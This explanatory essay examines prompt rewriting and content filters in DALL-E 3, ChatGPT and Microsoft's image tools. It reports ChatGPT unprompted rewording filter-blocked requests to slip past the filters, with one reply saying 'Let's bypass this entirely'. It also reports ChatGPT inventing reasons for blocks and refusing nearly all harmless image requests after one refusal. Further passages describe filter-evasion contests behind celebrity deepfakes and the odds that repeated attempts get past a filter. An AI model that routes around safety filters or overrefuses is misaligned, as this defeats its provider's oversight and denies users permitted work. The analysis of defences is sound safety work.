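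Anyone who asked for four pictures and got one could have argued with ChatGPT about it without the leak. The leak showed that the limit was an instruction and perhaps not a technical restriction. Nerdschalk thought cost was an understandable reason for the limit, but that OpenAI should have told users from the start that ChatGPT would not make several images.

One success with the image limit doesn't mean the other rules were as easy to override. A user who talked ChatGPT out of its rule on public figures still had to get past OpenAI's blocklist and output filter. OpenAI has described no second check for dead artists such as Picasso. The leaked text doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a reader has to compare it with the system card to work out which rules might have no second check.

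### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

The argument for secrecy is that a rule without a second check becomes weaker once people know it. Conitzer and Leben accept this for some subjects. They write that if a prompt is meant to stop a model from giving out plans for a crime, knowing its wording may help someone get around it. They conclude that the right amount of openness may depend on the content.

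They favour publishing most rules, though. Outsiders can find mistakes in a published rule and argue about whether it is good. Companies can also see that their competitors are taking precautions, which gives them less reason to drop their own for fear of falling behind.

Researchers have a more practical reason to want a dated copy of the instructions, which helps with Salvaggio's problem of telling the rewriter's effects from the generator's. When Conitzer noticed a change in how ChatGPT's pictures showed groups of people, he could connect it to the rule that OpenAI had just deleted. Someone who had only the pictures might have concluded that OpenAI had changed the image model.

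Secrecy also worked badly here. The artist rule was on a public blog four days after the system card appeared, so anyone who wanted to get around it could read it. Mostly ordinary users remained uninformed, since they had no reason to look for leaked prompts, though they could have used the information. Someone who can't have a picture in Klimt's style might be happy with one in Goya's, but they would need to know about the cut-off date to ask for it. OpenAI could have explained the policy in plain language without publishing the exact instructions, and this would have given little help to anyone trying to defeat it.

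OpenAI has since become more relaxed about leaks, though not about publishing its prompts. Conitzer and Leben thought in 2024 that it had not tried very hard to hide the DALL-E rules. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, Willison (2025) wrote that the company mostly no longer seemed to try to prevent its system prompts from leaking. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin said publicly that a system message had had unintended effects. The company's statement didn't include the wording, so Willison compared leaked copies from before and after the fix in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). Some other companies are more open. Meta's assistant gave Willison detailed descriptions of its 16 tools when he asked, and he noted that Mistral released the prompts of its coding agent Vibe along with the source code.

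### What users recovered in 2025 and 2026

After OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a newer image tool, `image_gen`, users extracted its instructions too. *ChatGPT 5 tools* (sethrj, 2025) records a description of the tool that GPT-5 gave in August 2025. The function was still called `text2im`, and it took a prompt, a size, a number of images, a transparent-background setting and references to earlier pictures. The description reads like the model's own summary, so the details need some caution. Such descriptions can be accurate, though. In January 2026 ChatGPT described a tool for downloading files, and Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, confirmed with experiments and web server logs that the tool behaved as described.

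An unofficial copy of ChatGPT's instructions dated 14 April 2026 has a much shorter image policy than the DALL-E instructions did. Its section on the image tool has no cut-off year for artists and no procedure for replacing names or characters. ChatGPT is supposed to politely refuse requests that violate the content policy and offer no suggestions, whereas in 2023 it was supposed to recommend other ideas. The image function also has a field for whether the user wants a change of style, and the examples include the Japanese animation studio Ghibli and The Simpsons.

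According to the copy, the prompt field still exists but is deprecated, and ChatGPT should leave it empty because the system works out what to draw from the conversation. If the copy is accurate, ChatGPT no longer uses that field to write the kind of prompt Willison found for his pelican images. Developers who call the image tool through OpenAI's API still get a revised prompt back.

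## Users who asked for their prompts to be passed on unchanged

When OpenAI opened DALL-E 3 to outside developers in November 2023, some of them got pictures containing many things they had not asked for. One developer, ajavamind, sent the API the words "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees". The picture came back with a 91-word prompt that described a towering sunflower, bees with pollen on their bodies, and wispy clouds streaking the sky. The developer thought it was beautiful but "too much", and tried again with an extra sentence telling the system not to revise the prompt. GPT-4 revised it anyway. Ajavamind then complained on OpenAI's forum in a thread titled *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*. A list of related threads under *This might help some people out* shows that the complaint drew 28 replies and more than 32,000 views, while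 a similar one from 2024 had about 500 views.

Another developer discovered the rewriting in the data that the API returned. *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!* describes how the developer sent the prompt "images of ducks" and received a response with a field called `revised_prompt`, which the developer had never seen with DALL-E 2. The field contained six sentences about ripples, reeds and "charming waterfowls". Three requests for "images of toys" then produced three different scenes full of toys, one of which had alphabet blocks spelling "play", "fun" and "joy".

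The `revised_prompt` field goes to the developer's program, which can display it or ignore it, so a person using the app might never learn that GPT-4 had rewritten their prompt.

Rewriting could also remove details the user had asked for. A developer in ajavamind's thread asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. GPT-4 replaced the logo in the prompt with an emblem for "the concept of openness and artificial intelligence", and DALL-E 3 drew a green coin with a dollar sign. The change probably came from the policy of describing branded objects generically.

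### Why people wanted the exact prompt

Most users had ordinary reasons for asking. In *DEsignBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested DALL-E 3 on design work at Microsoft in October 2023. They sometimes asked ChatGPT to repeat a prompt exactly so that they could change a few words in a controlled way or reproduce an earlier picture. If ChatGPT paraphrases the whole description each time, a designer who changes "red" to "blue" can't tell which differences in the picture come from the change of colour.

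They also saw uses for rewriting. They found that ChatGPT's longer prompts helped other companies' image generators too, and used these prompts by default in their tests. For complicated designs such as posters and book covers, they asked ChatGPT for even more detail. The same designer may well want some prompts expanded and others passed on unchanged.

ajavamind wanted simpler pictures. The developer compared this with photography, where removing distractions can make an image stronger, and pointed out that GPT-4 assumed the opposite. Somebody else in the thread complained that the rewrites often dropped specific details from the original prompt. This is a more serious problem than extra clouds, since a developer who has carefully specified something presumably needs it.

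By asking for their prompts to be used verbatim, users could also compare pictures made with and without most of the rewriting. Microsoft recommended this comparison to its Azure customers in 2024 as a way to understand the "impact and value" of the feature.

### The sentence that reduced rewriting

OpenAI told developers in its guide to the new model that they could not disable the rewriting "at the moment", but could get close to their own wording by putting instructions to the rewriter in the prompt. OpenAI's API documentation included a sentence for this, which a developer quoted in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*. An OpenAI employee who worked on DALL-E 3 posted almost the same sentence in ajavamind's thread, along with a milder one for prompts that were already long. Microsoft included OpenAI's sentence in its Azure documentation and told customers they could use it to "bypass" the rewriting.

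The sentence contained a reason for leaving the prompt unchanged and an instruction not to add detail. GPT-4, which rewrote the prompts, had no way to check whether the reason was true, so anyone could use the sentence for any image.

The workaround gave mixed results. ajavamind reported that GPT-4 left the sunflower prompt unchanged when given OpenAI's main suggested sentence, but with the milder one it still rewrote the prompt, comparing the sunflower's leaves to "knights guarding a castle". The OpenAI employee replied that this was expected, since the milder sentence worked only with long, detailed prompts. The developer who quoted the documentation found that the main sentence worked "pretty well", though GPT-4 still changed some prompts. Others in ajavamind's thread wrote their own versions. One user was sure that theirs worked, but another tried it with a short prompt and found that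 it didn't. A user still recommended the workaround in the 2024 thread *I don't like my prompts being revised*.

These are anecdotes, and people who had trouble were probably more likely to post. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. In December 2023, the researchers ran an online experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture, some with DALL-E 3's normal rewriting and some with as little rewriting as possible. For the second group, the researchers' software put a hidden instruction before each prompt, telling GPT-4 to leave the text unchanged. They report that this substantially reduced how often and how much GPT-4 changed prompts, but that some rewriting still occurred. Neither group knew that a model might rewrite their words.

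The results were probably uneven partly because the API had fields for a picture's size, style and quality, but none for instructions about rewriting. Developers had to put those instructions in the same field as the description, and GPT-4 had to separate the two.

### One model with two jobs

In the leaked October 2023 instructions that Willison reproduced, OpenAI told ChatGPT to replace real people's names "EVEN WHEN the instructions ask for the prompt to not be changed", although it was also telling developers how to ask for no changes.

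A rewriter could follow both. It would leave "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees" unchanged, and it would replace only the name in "acrylic painting of Barack Obama with bees". This would have satisfied ajavamind, who wrote that a rewrite for safety reasons was fine when needed.

The same model had to improve the picture, obey the user and enforce the policy in a single prompt. A user's request for no changes covers names, which the policy may require the model to change, as well as decorative details such as clouds, so the model has to recognise that it may grant only part of the request. A model that is too cautious may keep changing harmless prompts. The user sees only the result and may not be able to tell whether a change was made for decoration or for policy.

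OpenAI could have enforced the policy in a separate step and let users turn off only the step that added detail. The extra step would have added delay, which was one reason the company had launched without the second rewriting model it had tested.

It isn't clear how often a name was kept when a user asked for the prompt to be passed on verbatim. OpenAI's and Microsoft's documentation gives no figures. Microsoft warned that the system might still "alter specific details", which could reflect a rule that protected names, but could equally reflect embellishment that remained despite the request. The leaked rule was for ChatGPT, and the API's rewriter may have had different instructions.

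### What a verbatim request left in place

Azure's content filter ran between the rewriter and DALL-E 3, so asking for a prompt to be passed on unchanged did not turn the filter off. According to Microsoft's 2026 documentation, the filter also evaluates the finished picture "when applicable", and a blocked request returns the category and severity of the problem.

Microsoft described these protections in more detail in a lawsuit over stolen Azure access. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the filter used classifiers for four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft also monitored accounts for patterns of abuse, and staff could review flagged prompts and suspend a customer. Here is what a successful verbatim request would have done to each part:

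| Part of the Azure service | Effect of a verbatim request |
|---|---|
| Extra detail from the rewriter | Mostly gone |
| Replacement of public figures and protected characters | Possibly weaker, but Microsoft gives no figures |
| Filter on the prompt | Still on, and checking words closer to the user's own |
| Filter on the finished picture | Still on |
| Abuse monitoring | Still on, unless Microsoft had let the customer turn it off |

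For some requests, this could make the filter more effective, since the rewriter would not have put them in milder words first.

The risk was greater with public figures and copyrighted characters, because the filter's four categories cover neither. The complaint lists both, along with deceptive pictures of political candidates, among the risks that rewriting was meant to reduce. Microsoft also had blocklists, and it later wrote that its filters had rejected some requests for pictures of celebrities. A verbatim request therefore weakened one of the few measures meant to protect real people.

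Any customer could weaken the rewriting by adding a sentence, but Microsoft was much stricter about who could change the filters. Only customers it had approved had full control over them, while others could adjust some settings.

### The lawsuit over stolen Azure keys

CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft filed its original complaint against ten people it could not yet name in a Virginia federal court on 19 December 2024. Microsoft alleged that they had used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's program, to make harmful images with its Azure OpenAI Service. The court made the case public in January 2025. Masada announced for Microsoft in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that a court order had allowed the company to seize a website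 the group relied on.

The amended complaint of February 2025 named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members of the network built the tools, others adapted them and supplied them to users, often at different prices, and the users made the pictures, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. It discovered the stolen keys in late July 2024 and says the fraudulent use of its service lasted from then until at least September.

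In one paragraph of its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that the defendants designed their image-making software to try to prevent Azure from revising a user's prompt, and that the software also reported when Azure had rejected a prompt for violating the content policy. Microsoft argues that these two features, together with the stolen access, helped the defendants find ways around its safeguards. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* describes a similar allegation in the original complaint.

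Microsoft does not explain how the software tried to prevent revision. The defendants might have used the sentence that OpenAI and Microsoft had published, but the complaint contains no evidence either way. The complaint is also inconsistent about when rewriting happens. Its paragraph on the software gives the example of a prompt with words that trigger the content filter, but an earlier paragraph, like the documentation, states that Azure transforms all prompts.

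Microsoft objected in court to something its own documentation had taught customers to do, but legally this is not much of a contradiction. Customers had agreed to Microsoft's terms and paid for the service, whereas the defendants, if the allegations are true, had stolen their access. The seven legal claims concern things like unauthorised access, getting around technical protections, and interfering with customers' contracts, and none specifically mentions prompt revision. Microsoft sued three of the unnamed defendants for using its systems unlawfully even though they did not appear to have made prohibited pictures.

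The complaint lists prompt transformation among the default protections, next to content filters and blocklists. This is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's documentation, which explains how to bypass it. A company would not normally publish such instructions for a protection it relied on, so Microsoft probably thought of the rewriter mainly as a way to improve pictures, at least when it wrote the instructions.

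Avoiding the rewriter evidently did not let the software's users avoid Microsoft's filters as well. In a May 2025 article, Microsoft writes that they repeatedly reworked prompts that the filters had blocked, and sometimes described a celebrity's appearance after the filters had rejected a request for that celebrity. Microsoft adds that it has since addressed the methods they used.

Both the allegations and the account of the investigation come from Microsoft. Its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's legal actions through June 2026, lists the operation as a success because Microsoft seized the domains the group used to sell access, but does not mention a verdict.

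### Microsoft withdraws the advice

The Azure page with the bypass sentence includes a sample response from 9 July 2024, less than three weeks before the first stolen-key activity in the complaint. Microsoft later removed the sentence and all the advice on reducing the rewriting, but kept the sample. It gave no reason. The lawsuit is an obvious possibility, but the later version of the page is undated, so Microsoft may have removed the advice before it sued.

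By 2026, Microsoft was telling customers that prompt transformation "can't be disabled or customized" for DALL-E 3. Its 2024 page had also stated that Azure offered no setting for it. In both years GPT-4 processed every prompt, and the sentence could only get it to return something close to the original. The main change was that Microsoft no longer recommended the sentence, though nothing on the 2026 page rules out that it would still have worked.

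Microsoft also weakened its claims about the safety benefits of rewriting. On its 2024 page, it claimed that the rewriter's safety enhancements "steer the model away" from public figures, studios' characters and other harmful content. On the 2026 page, it describes them as guidance "intended to reduce requests for disallowed content" and refers readers to the content filtering page for information on enforcement.

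The new wording came too late to matter much. According to a notice on the same page, Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on 4 March 2026, and existing deployments no longer work. OpenAI's API reference now lists the `revised_prompt` field, for programs that call an image model directly, as applying only to DALL-E 3. Microsoft states that prompt transformation isn't available for models that don't return this field. Developers who call those models directly no longer need a special sentence to keep their prompts unchanged, and the filters have to work without a rewriter.

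## Assistants that rephrase a request after it is blocked

When a filter blocks a prompt that a developer's program sent directly to an image model, the program gets an error and somebody has to decide what to do next. In ChatGPT with DALL-E 3, the error went to the chat model, which could immediately write another prompt.

ChatGPT requested images through a tool call, which returned a short text message whether the request succeeded or was blocked. In the browser traffic that Willison inspected in October 2023, a successful request returned a message that the pictures were already on the user's screen. After a block, ChatGPT received a content policy error instead. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Fugazi (erratic)*, it did not receive the reason for the block. It then told the user about the problem and either suggested a new wording or tried one. If the filters blocked that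 prompt too, the process repeated.

Most of the evidence for this loop comes from users who posted their conversations on forums, usually because a harmless request had failed. People whose second attempt worked had little reason to post. These conversations also show only what ChatGPT wrote to the user, which may differ from what it sent to the image tool. Still, the reports are very similar.

### Tulips for a colouring book

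The longest example is in *Can not generate Quilts, or textile images in ChatGPT*, a forum thread apparently from early 2025. A user asked for a floral pattern in the style of old fabrics, and a filter blocked the request. ChatGPT suggested that words like "quilt" and "patchwork" had triggered the filter, and proposed calling the design a floral grid, "avoiding trigger terms while keeping the exact same vibe".

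A later post describes an attempt to make Art Nouveau flower designs for a colouring book, starting with tulips. When the request was blocked, ChatGPT first said the cause was the phrase "adult coloring books", then any mention of colouring books. It later said the word "outlined" might be the cause. After five versions were blocked, ChatGPT told the user "You've done everything right" and proposed moving on to daffodils, but that request also failed.

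A name that ChatGPT added to the prompt may have caused the block. The user had asked only for Art Nouveau, but ChatGPT's prompt mentioned the artist Alphonse Mucha, whose work continued after the 1912 cutoff in ChatGPT's own tool instructions. Another forum member noticed this and got a picture after removing the name. ChatGPT had not included Mucha in the possible causes it listed for the user.

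Users had reported the same thing earlier. In *Content policy issues with prompts*, from November 2023, a user complained that ChatGPT couldn't identify the problem with a prompt but offered to fix it anyway, and that the filter then rejected ChatGPT's version. In February 2025, according to *Unable to generate image*, filters blocked prompts containing "rose" and "pink". One user posted a reply in which ChatGPT said it would try again "with a more neutral approach" and then said that this had failed too. It seems to have retried without waiting for permission. Users wrote that OpenAI had announced a fix, but "rose" still caused trouble afterwards.

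### Three results of a new wording

Rewording a request can get past a mistaken block. In the quilt thread, a forum member replaced "roses" with "damasks" and "dusty rose" with "dusty antique pink", and got a floral pattern. OpenAI had no known policy against pictures of roses, so the original request should not have been blocked.

Rewording can also turn a blocked request into one the policy permits. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark from a copyrighted photograph of a room. ChatGPT refused, but sometimes offered to draw a clean version of the room instead. The drawing would have given the user a usable picture without removing the watermark from the photograph.

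The safety failure occurs when the new wording removes the words that triggered the filter but still describes the forbidden picture. If OpenAI did prohibit pictures of roses, the assistant would have supplied a visual synonym, "damasks", and the new prompt would have produced exactly what the policy was meant to prevent.

When an assistant rephrases a blocked request, a text filter can't distinguish a rewording that corrects a mistaken block from one that evades a justified block, because the text can be the same in both cases and the filter can't identify its own mistakes. 404 Media reported a similar case at Microsoft, whose Bing Image Creator blocked "Julius Caesar" but drew a Roman leader for "Caesar". Dropping the first name corrects the problem if the block was an error, but evades the filter if Microsoft had a reason to keep him out of pictures.

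### Why the user need not intend it

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that do what they asked. When a filter blocks a picture, the task is unfinished, and the assistant still has the user's description, its own earlier prompts, and the filter's decision on each one. Even if the filter gives no reason for a block, the assistant knows that one wording failed, which helps a little with the next attempt.

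The user in the quilt thread complained that blocking quilts was absurd but did not ask for a way around the filter, and ChatGPT proposed one anyway. During the tulip attempts, it wrote "Let's bypass this entirely" before suggesting a description that didn't mention colouring books. ChatGPT treated the blocks as mistakes. It was probably right, but it had received no explanation that supported this, so it could have made the same suggestion after a justified block.

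In these threads, ChatGPT tried to remove the blocked wording while keeping the picture the same. That would be enough to cause a safety failure if the filter had been right to block the picture. None of these users wanted a forbidden picture, so the threads don't show that rewording and retrying ever produced one.

ChatGPT was not especially good at rephrasing blocked requests. In *Why won't ChatGPT draw a stained glass rose?*, vague descriptions of red flowers produced hibiscus. Rewriting let ChatGPT avoid a blocked word, but it could also undo a user's fix. When other users replaced "rose" with more exact wording, ChatGPT put "rose" back as it rewrote the prompt.

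### How much repeated attempts help

If each attempt has a chance q of getting past the filters, and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 provide a realistic value for q. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke prohibited pictures, and 1.09% of them led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. With q = 0.0109, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.9891^10, or about 10.4%. With fifty attempts it would be about 42%, and it would take 64 to exceed 50%.

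These numbers are probably too high for someone who repeats the same prompt, because 1.09% is an average over many prompts. If 1.09% of prompts always succeeded and the rest never did, the average would be the same, but trying a randomly chosen prompt a hundred times would succeed only 1.09% of the time, compared with 67% if every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance. Real prompts are presumably somewhere in between. A developer in *Worried about being banned* reported that DALL-E 3 rejected "cross-stitch giraffe" every time. In *Nanny ChatGPT Irrational "violations of content policies" Errors*, a farm scene with a ram in chain mail failed, worked when the user asked ChatGPT to regenerate it, and failed again when the user asked for more ewes.

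An assistant that has found one of the words that caused a block can leave that word out of its next attempt, which may then have a higher chance of success (q) than the first. If so, the formula gives too low a figure.

A block can also make later attempts less likely to succeed. DeVilling tested this by hand in ChatGPT on 14 November 2025. In 30 conversations, DeVilling first asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark and then to draw a clean version of the room. ChatGPT refused both requests, even though it had sometimes suggested the second itself. DeVilling then asked for four harmless pictures in each conversation: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 requests. In ten other conversations without the watermark request, it drew all 40 pictures. It wrote a short computer program in every conversation, so the problem was confined to images.

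The success rate for the same harmless requests fell from 100% to about 3% after the refusals. *DALL·E becomes overly sensitive after one blocked image* describes a similar experience, in which the same prompt worked in a new chat. DeVilling suggests that ChatGPT may flag the whole conversation or a filter may connect new requests with old ones. The chat model may also just be continuing a pattern of refusals.

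The experiment covers one trigger, tested by one person on one day, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The claim that the effect did not fade over ten minutes is weaker, because DeVilling's analysis sorts all 120 attempts by elapsed time even though, according to a note in the paper, timing data were not systematically recorded for the first 20 of the 30 conversations.

### What OpenAI told ChatGPT to do after an error

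OpenAI did ban retries when high demand kept DALL-E from making all the requested pictures. In a tool message that leaked in autumn 2023 and was reported by The Decoder, it told ChatGPT not to retry until it received a new request. This would have kept ChatGPT from adding to the load, but was unrelated to policy. No similar ban for blocked prompts seems to have leaked. The July 2024 tool instructions that tykimos copied had detailed rules for changing a request before the first tool call, but none for what to do after a block.

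*GPT-5 System Prompt*, a leaked copy of ChatGPT's instructions dated 7 August 2025, already contained the ban on offering suggestions that appears in the April 2026 copy. The ban would stop ChatGPT from proposing a new wording for a request it had itself identified as forbidden. The instructions are less clear about what ChatGPT should do when a filter blocks a request that looks innocent, as in the quilt thread. Their general part told ChatGPT not to end with offers like "would you like me to" and to take the next step if it was obvious. After an apparently mistaken block, that step could easily be another attempt at the image.

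ChatGPT still offered DeVilling an alternative three months later. DeVilling was using the newer GPT-5.1, so OpenAI may have changed the rule by then. Alternatively, ChatGPT may not have followed the rule.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to prevent automatic retries. OpenAI could enforce this in ordinary code by allowing no further tool call after a block until the user writes again. Honest users would then have to deal with every mistaken block themselves. This rule would also have stopped few of the attempts in the tulip conversation, where ChatGPT usually asked before trying again and the user agreed. A ban on suggestions would have stopped more of them, but it would also keep ChatGPT from telling users about permitted alternatives.

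Vague error messages make it harder for an assistant to work out which words to avoid, but it can still guess, and users may mistake its guess for the actual policy. ChatGPT told the quilt user that words like "fabric" could violate restrictions on the commercial use of real textiles, an explanation it appears to have invented. OpenAI's help page *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* lists broad reasons such as content violations and security, so it would not have helped much. Developers using DALL-E 3 couldn't see the wording that the filter had blocked, because a failed request returned no revised prompt.

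A message can show an honest user which part of the system stopped a request without showing what triggered the block or what to change. Google Cloud, for example, distinguishes between refusals by its Gemini model, which usually come with a text explanation, and blocks by safety filters.

A limit per conversation would stop long runs of attempts. In DeVilling's results, a single forbidden request made image generation almost useless for the rest of the chat, which suggests how disruptive an overly strict limit could be. Users can also easily escape such a limit by starting a new conversation, which ChatGPT recommended in four cases. The limit mainly hurts people who don't know this or who need the earlier conversation for their work.

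Per-account limits are harder to escape. OpenAI checks image use for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. But for ordinary image requests, if blocks were counted across an account, users could be punished for prompts they never wrote. A participant in the thread about bans made this point, saying that API users could at least be banned for their own words and not for "what an invisible AI composed".

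Another option is to check the original request as well as the rewrite, which would catch words that a rewriter had removed before the request reached a filter like Microsoft's on Azure. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* states that its automated tools check users' prompts, the models' answers and uploaded files. But if every block on the original request were final, the assistant could never correct a mistaken one, and the system would reject requests that a rewriter could make acceptable, for instance by replacing a famous athlete with an unnamed one. It would make more sense to reserve final blocks for the most serious categories and treat other flags as a reason to examine the rewrite more carefully.

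An output filter avoids much of the problem because it checks the picture, as in the example of ketchup used for blood. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), tests of the standard mode produced 685 pictures that violated policy. The image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. Repeated attempts can still get a picture through, since every new picture is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. The provider also has to pay for pictures that nobody sees, and a user blocked by mistake has waited for nothing and may not know which words to change.

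Finally, a developer can keep the loop but change its goal from getting a prompt past the filter, as in ChatGPT, to making the picture safe. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that checks both the prompt and the picture, and rewrites the prompt only if the picture is unsafe. In one example used to build its training data, a prompt for a cute puppy produced a violent scene, and the new prompt describes a puppy playing in the park. The instructions call for an "extremely conservative" model with no tolerance for questionable content, so honest users would probably have some harmless pictures changed too.

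## The Microsoft Designer and Copilot Designer episodes of 2024

Microsoft gave the public free access to DALL-E 3 through products that had their own safeguards. In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter, and journalists traced them to groups that used one of these products. That winter, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tried to get DALL-E 3 withdrawn, first inside the company and then by writing to US officials. Microsoft's products may not have rewritten prompts the way ChatGPT did, so these apparent failures of prompt rewriting may have had another cause.

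### How Microsoft's products reached DALL-E 3

Microsoft kept renaming its image generator. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024), Copilot Designer started in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator. Microsoft moved it to DALL-E 3 in early October 2023, before OpenAI opened the model to ChatGPT Plus customers. In February 2024 Microsoft said people could reach the generator through Designer's website or by asking Copilot, its chat assistant.

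In Copilot, a chat model passed users' image requests to DALL-E 3. *Copilot System Prompt*, a leaked copy of its instructions from March 2024, lists a tool called `graphic_art` that takes a text description of the image. Only the chat model could call this tool, so it supplied the description, though it may often have just copied the user's words. The leaked copy comes from an anonymous website, but Embrace The Red's *M365 Copilot image generation without authentication* reports that a security researcher found a similar tool, `designer_graphic_art`, in the business version of Copilot. Microsoft wrote that Copilot might use a language model to add detail to ambiguous prompts, and that users could see the revised text in their chat history. It called this "prompt enrichment" and described it as a way to give users what they wanted, not as a safeguard.

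Much less is known about Designer's website, where users typed a description into a box. Microsoft doesn't seem to have documented a rewriter there at the time, but something probably added words to some prompts. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* covers users' suspicion that Bing Image Creator sometimes added the phrase "ethnically ambiguous", which had appeared in the pictures. Ordinary code could add a fixed phrase like that without a language model. The forum post *DALL-E 3 Prompting* gives one user's impression, from comparing the two companies' services, that OpenAI's often simplified or rewrote prompts while Designer kept to the wording it received.

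| Route to DALL-E 3 | Evidence of a rewriter in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Azure, for developers | Microsoft documented rewriting of every prompt |
| Copilot | A chat model supplied the prompt and sometimes added detail |
| Designer's website | Signs of added words, but no documented rewriter |

Microsoft's filters are better documented. In 2022 Microsoft was already using blocklists and classifiers on Image Creator prompts, and a few months later it said in *Building the New Bing* that it also blocked some finished images. It admitted that it sometimes blocked too much and let users appeal. Overblocking got worse when DALL-E 3 arrived. Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft* reports that Microsoft tightened the filters so much that the tool rejected prompts from its own random prompt generator.

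### A prompt that only Microsoft's version accepted

Josh McDuffie, a Canadian artist, tested the new Image Creator in October 2023 and got past its strict filters with a prompt that used a visual synonym for blood. The tool drew realistic pictures of politicians and members of ethnic minorities with gruesome neck wounds. *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023), a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, reports that when Fowler tried the same prompt elsewhere, all but one of about six competing generators refused it, and OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 blocked it.

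OpenAI and Microsoft used the same image model, so the difference probably came from the checks around it. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) attributes OpenAI's better moderation to its integration with ChatGPT. This is plausible, since a chat model can recognise a description of a wound even if the word "blood" is missing. But ChatGPT could have refused the prompt, or a filter could have blocked it, and Fowler's comparison doesn't show which happened. The comparison is also weak evidence that rewriting in particular made the difference, because a successful rewrite would have produced a harmless picture instead of a block.

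After Fowler contacted Microsoft's head of communications, the company said it had improved its safeguards and would catch similar prompts in future. The original prompt stopped working, and Fowler inferred that Microsoft had noticed the particular substitute wording. But when McDuffie changed a few words, Image Creator still produced people with injured necks and faces, with less blood. The tool sometimes displayed "Unsafe content detected" and sometimes produced the picture, so whatever check triggered that message caught only some of the pictures.

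### The Taylor Swift images

The sexual images of Swift first appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found one there from 6 January 2024. According to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), such images reached the messaging app Telegram 11 days later and X the day after that. They became widely known only on 24 January, when they flooded X. According to figures quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, one post got more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days.

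On 25 January the technology news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group dedicated to abusive pictures of women, where somebody had posted them a day before they spread widely on X. The site also found that the group used at least one free Microsoft image generator, Designer.

People had been getting past Designer's text filters with indirect descriptions. Platformer reported that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining attention. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that the company then strengthened Designer's protections further. According to VentureBeat, 404 Media found that the methods it knew about no longer worked after the update. Microsoft also warned that users who repeatedly tried to make prohibited content could lose access.

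It isn't certain that Designer made the images on X. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Designer had made them and had strengthened its safeguards "out of extreme caution", according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports OpenAI's statement that nobody had made them with ChatGPT or its API. Platformer nevertheless treats Designer's role as established. 404 Media has strong evidence that the Telegram group used Designer but weaker evidence that any particular picture came from it, because the group may also have used other generators. Microsoft was marking Designer's images with hidden data about their origin, which might have settled the question if the data had survived copying and reposting.

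#### Graphika's report

Graphika's report, published in early February, linked the pressure on Microsoft's filters to daily competitions on 4chan. For weeks, users had competed to find words that would get sexual images of famous women past the filters of tools including Designer, Bing Image Creator and DALL-E, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024). Swift was not the most frequent victim. Participants praised each other's pictures and asked for the prompts behind them, and one complained that a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of a nude.

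Competitions like these make a list of blocked words less effective. A single user may give up after a few blocked attempts, but here many people tried different wordings, and everyone could reuse the ones that worked. Microsoft could block each successful wording once it found out, but the players enjoyed looking for another. Graphika analyst Cristina López G. said the players saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'".

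A list of celebrities' names also doesn't protect people who aren't on it. Neil Turkewitz, a former music industry executive cited by VentureBeat, objected that Microsoft's changes might still allow sexual deepfakes of less famous people. No list could include everyone a user might want to humiliate. A ban on sexual pictures of any realistic person would protect more people, but it depends on a filter that can recognise such pictures.

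Microsoft's output filter, which checks finished pictures, should have been a better defence against indirect wording than its text filters, but if Designer did make the explicit images, both failed. A stricter setting might have caught more of them while also blocking more harmless pictures, but Microsoft has published no error rates to judge this by. A filter that looks only for nudity would also pass the swimsuit picture, since recognising a famous face is a separate task. OpenAI had added a filter for public figures to its own version of DALL-E 3 before launch.

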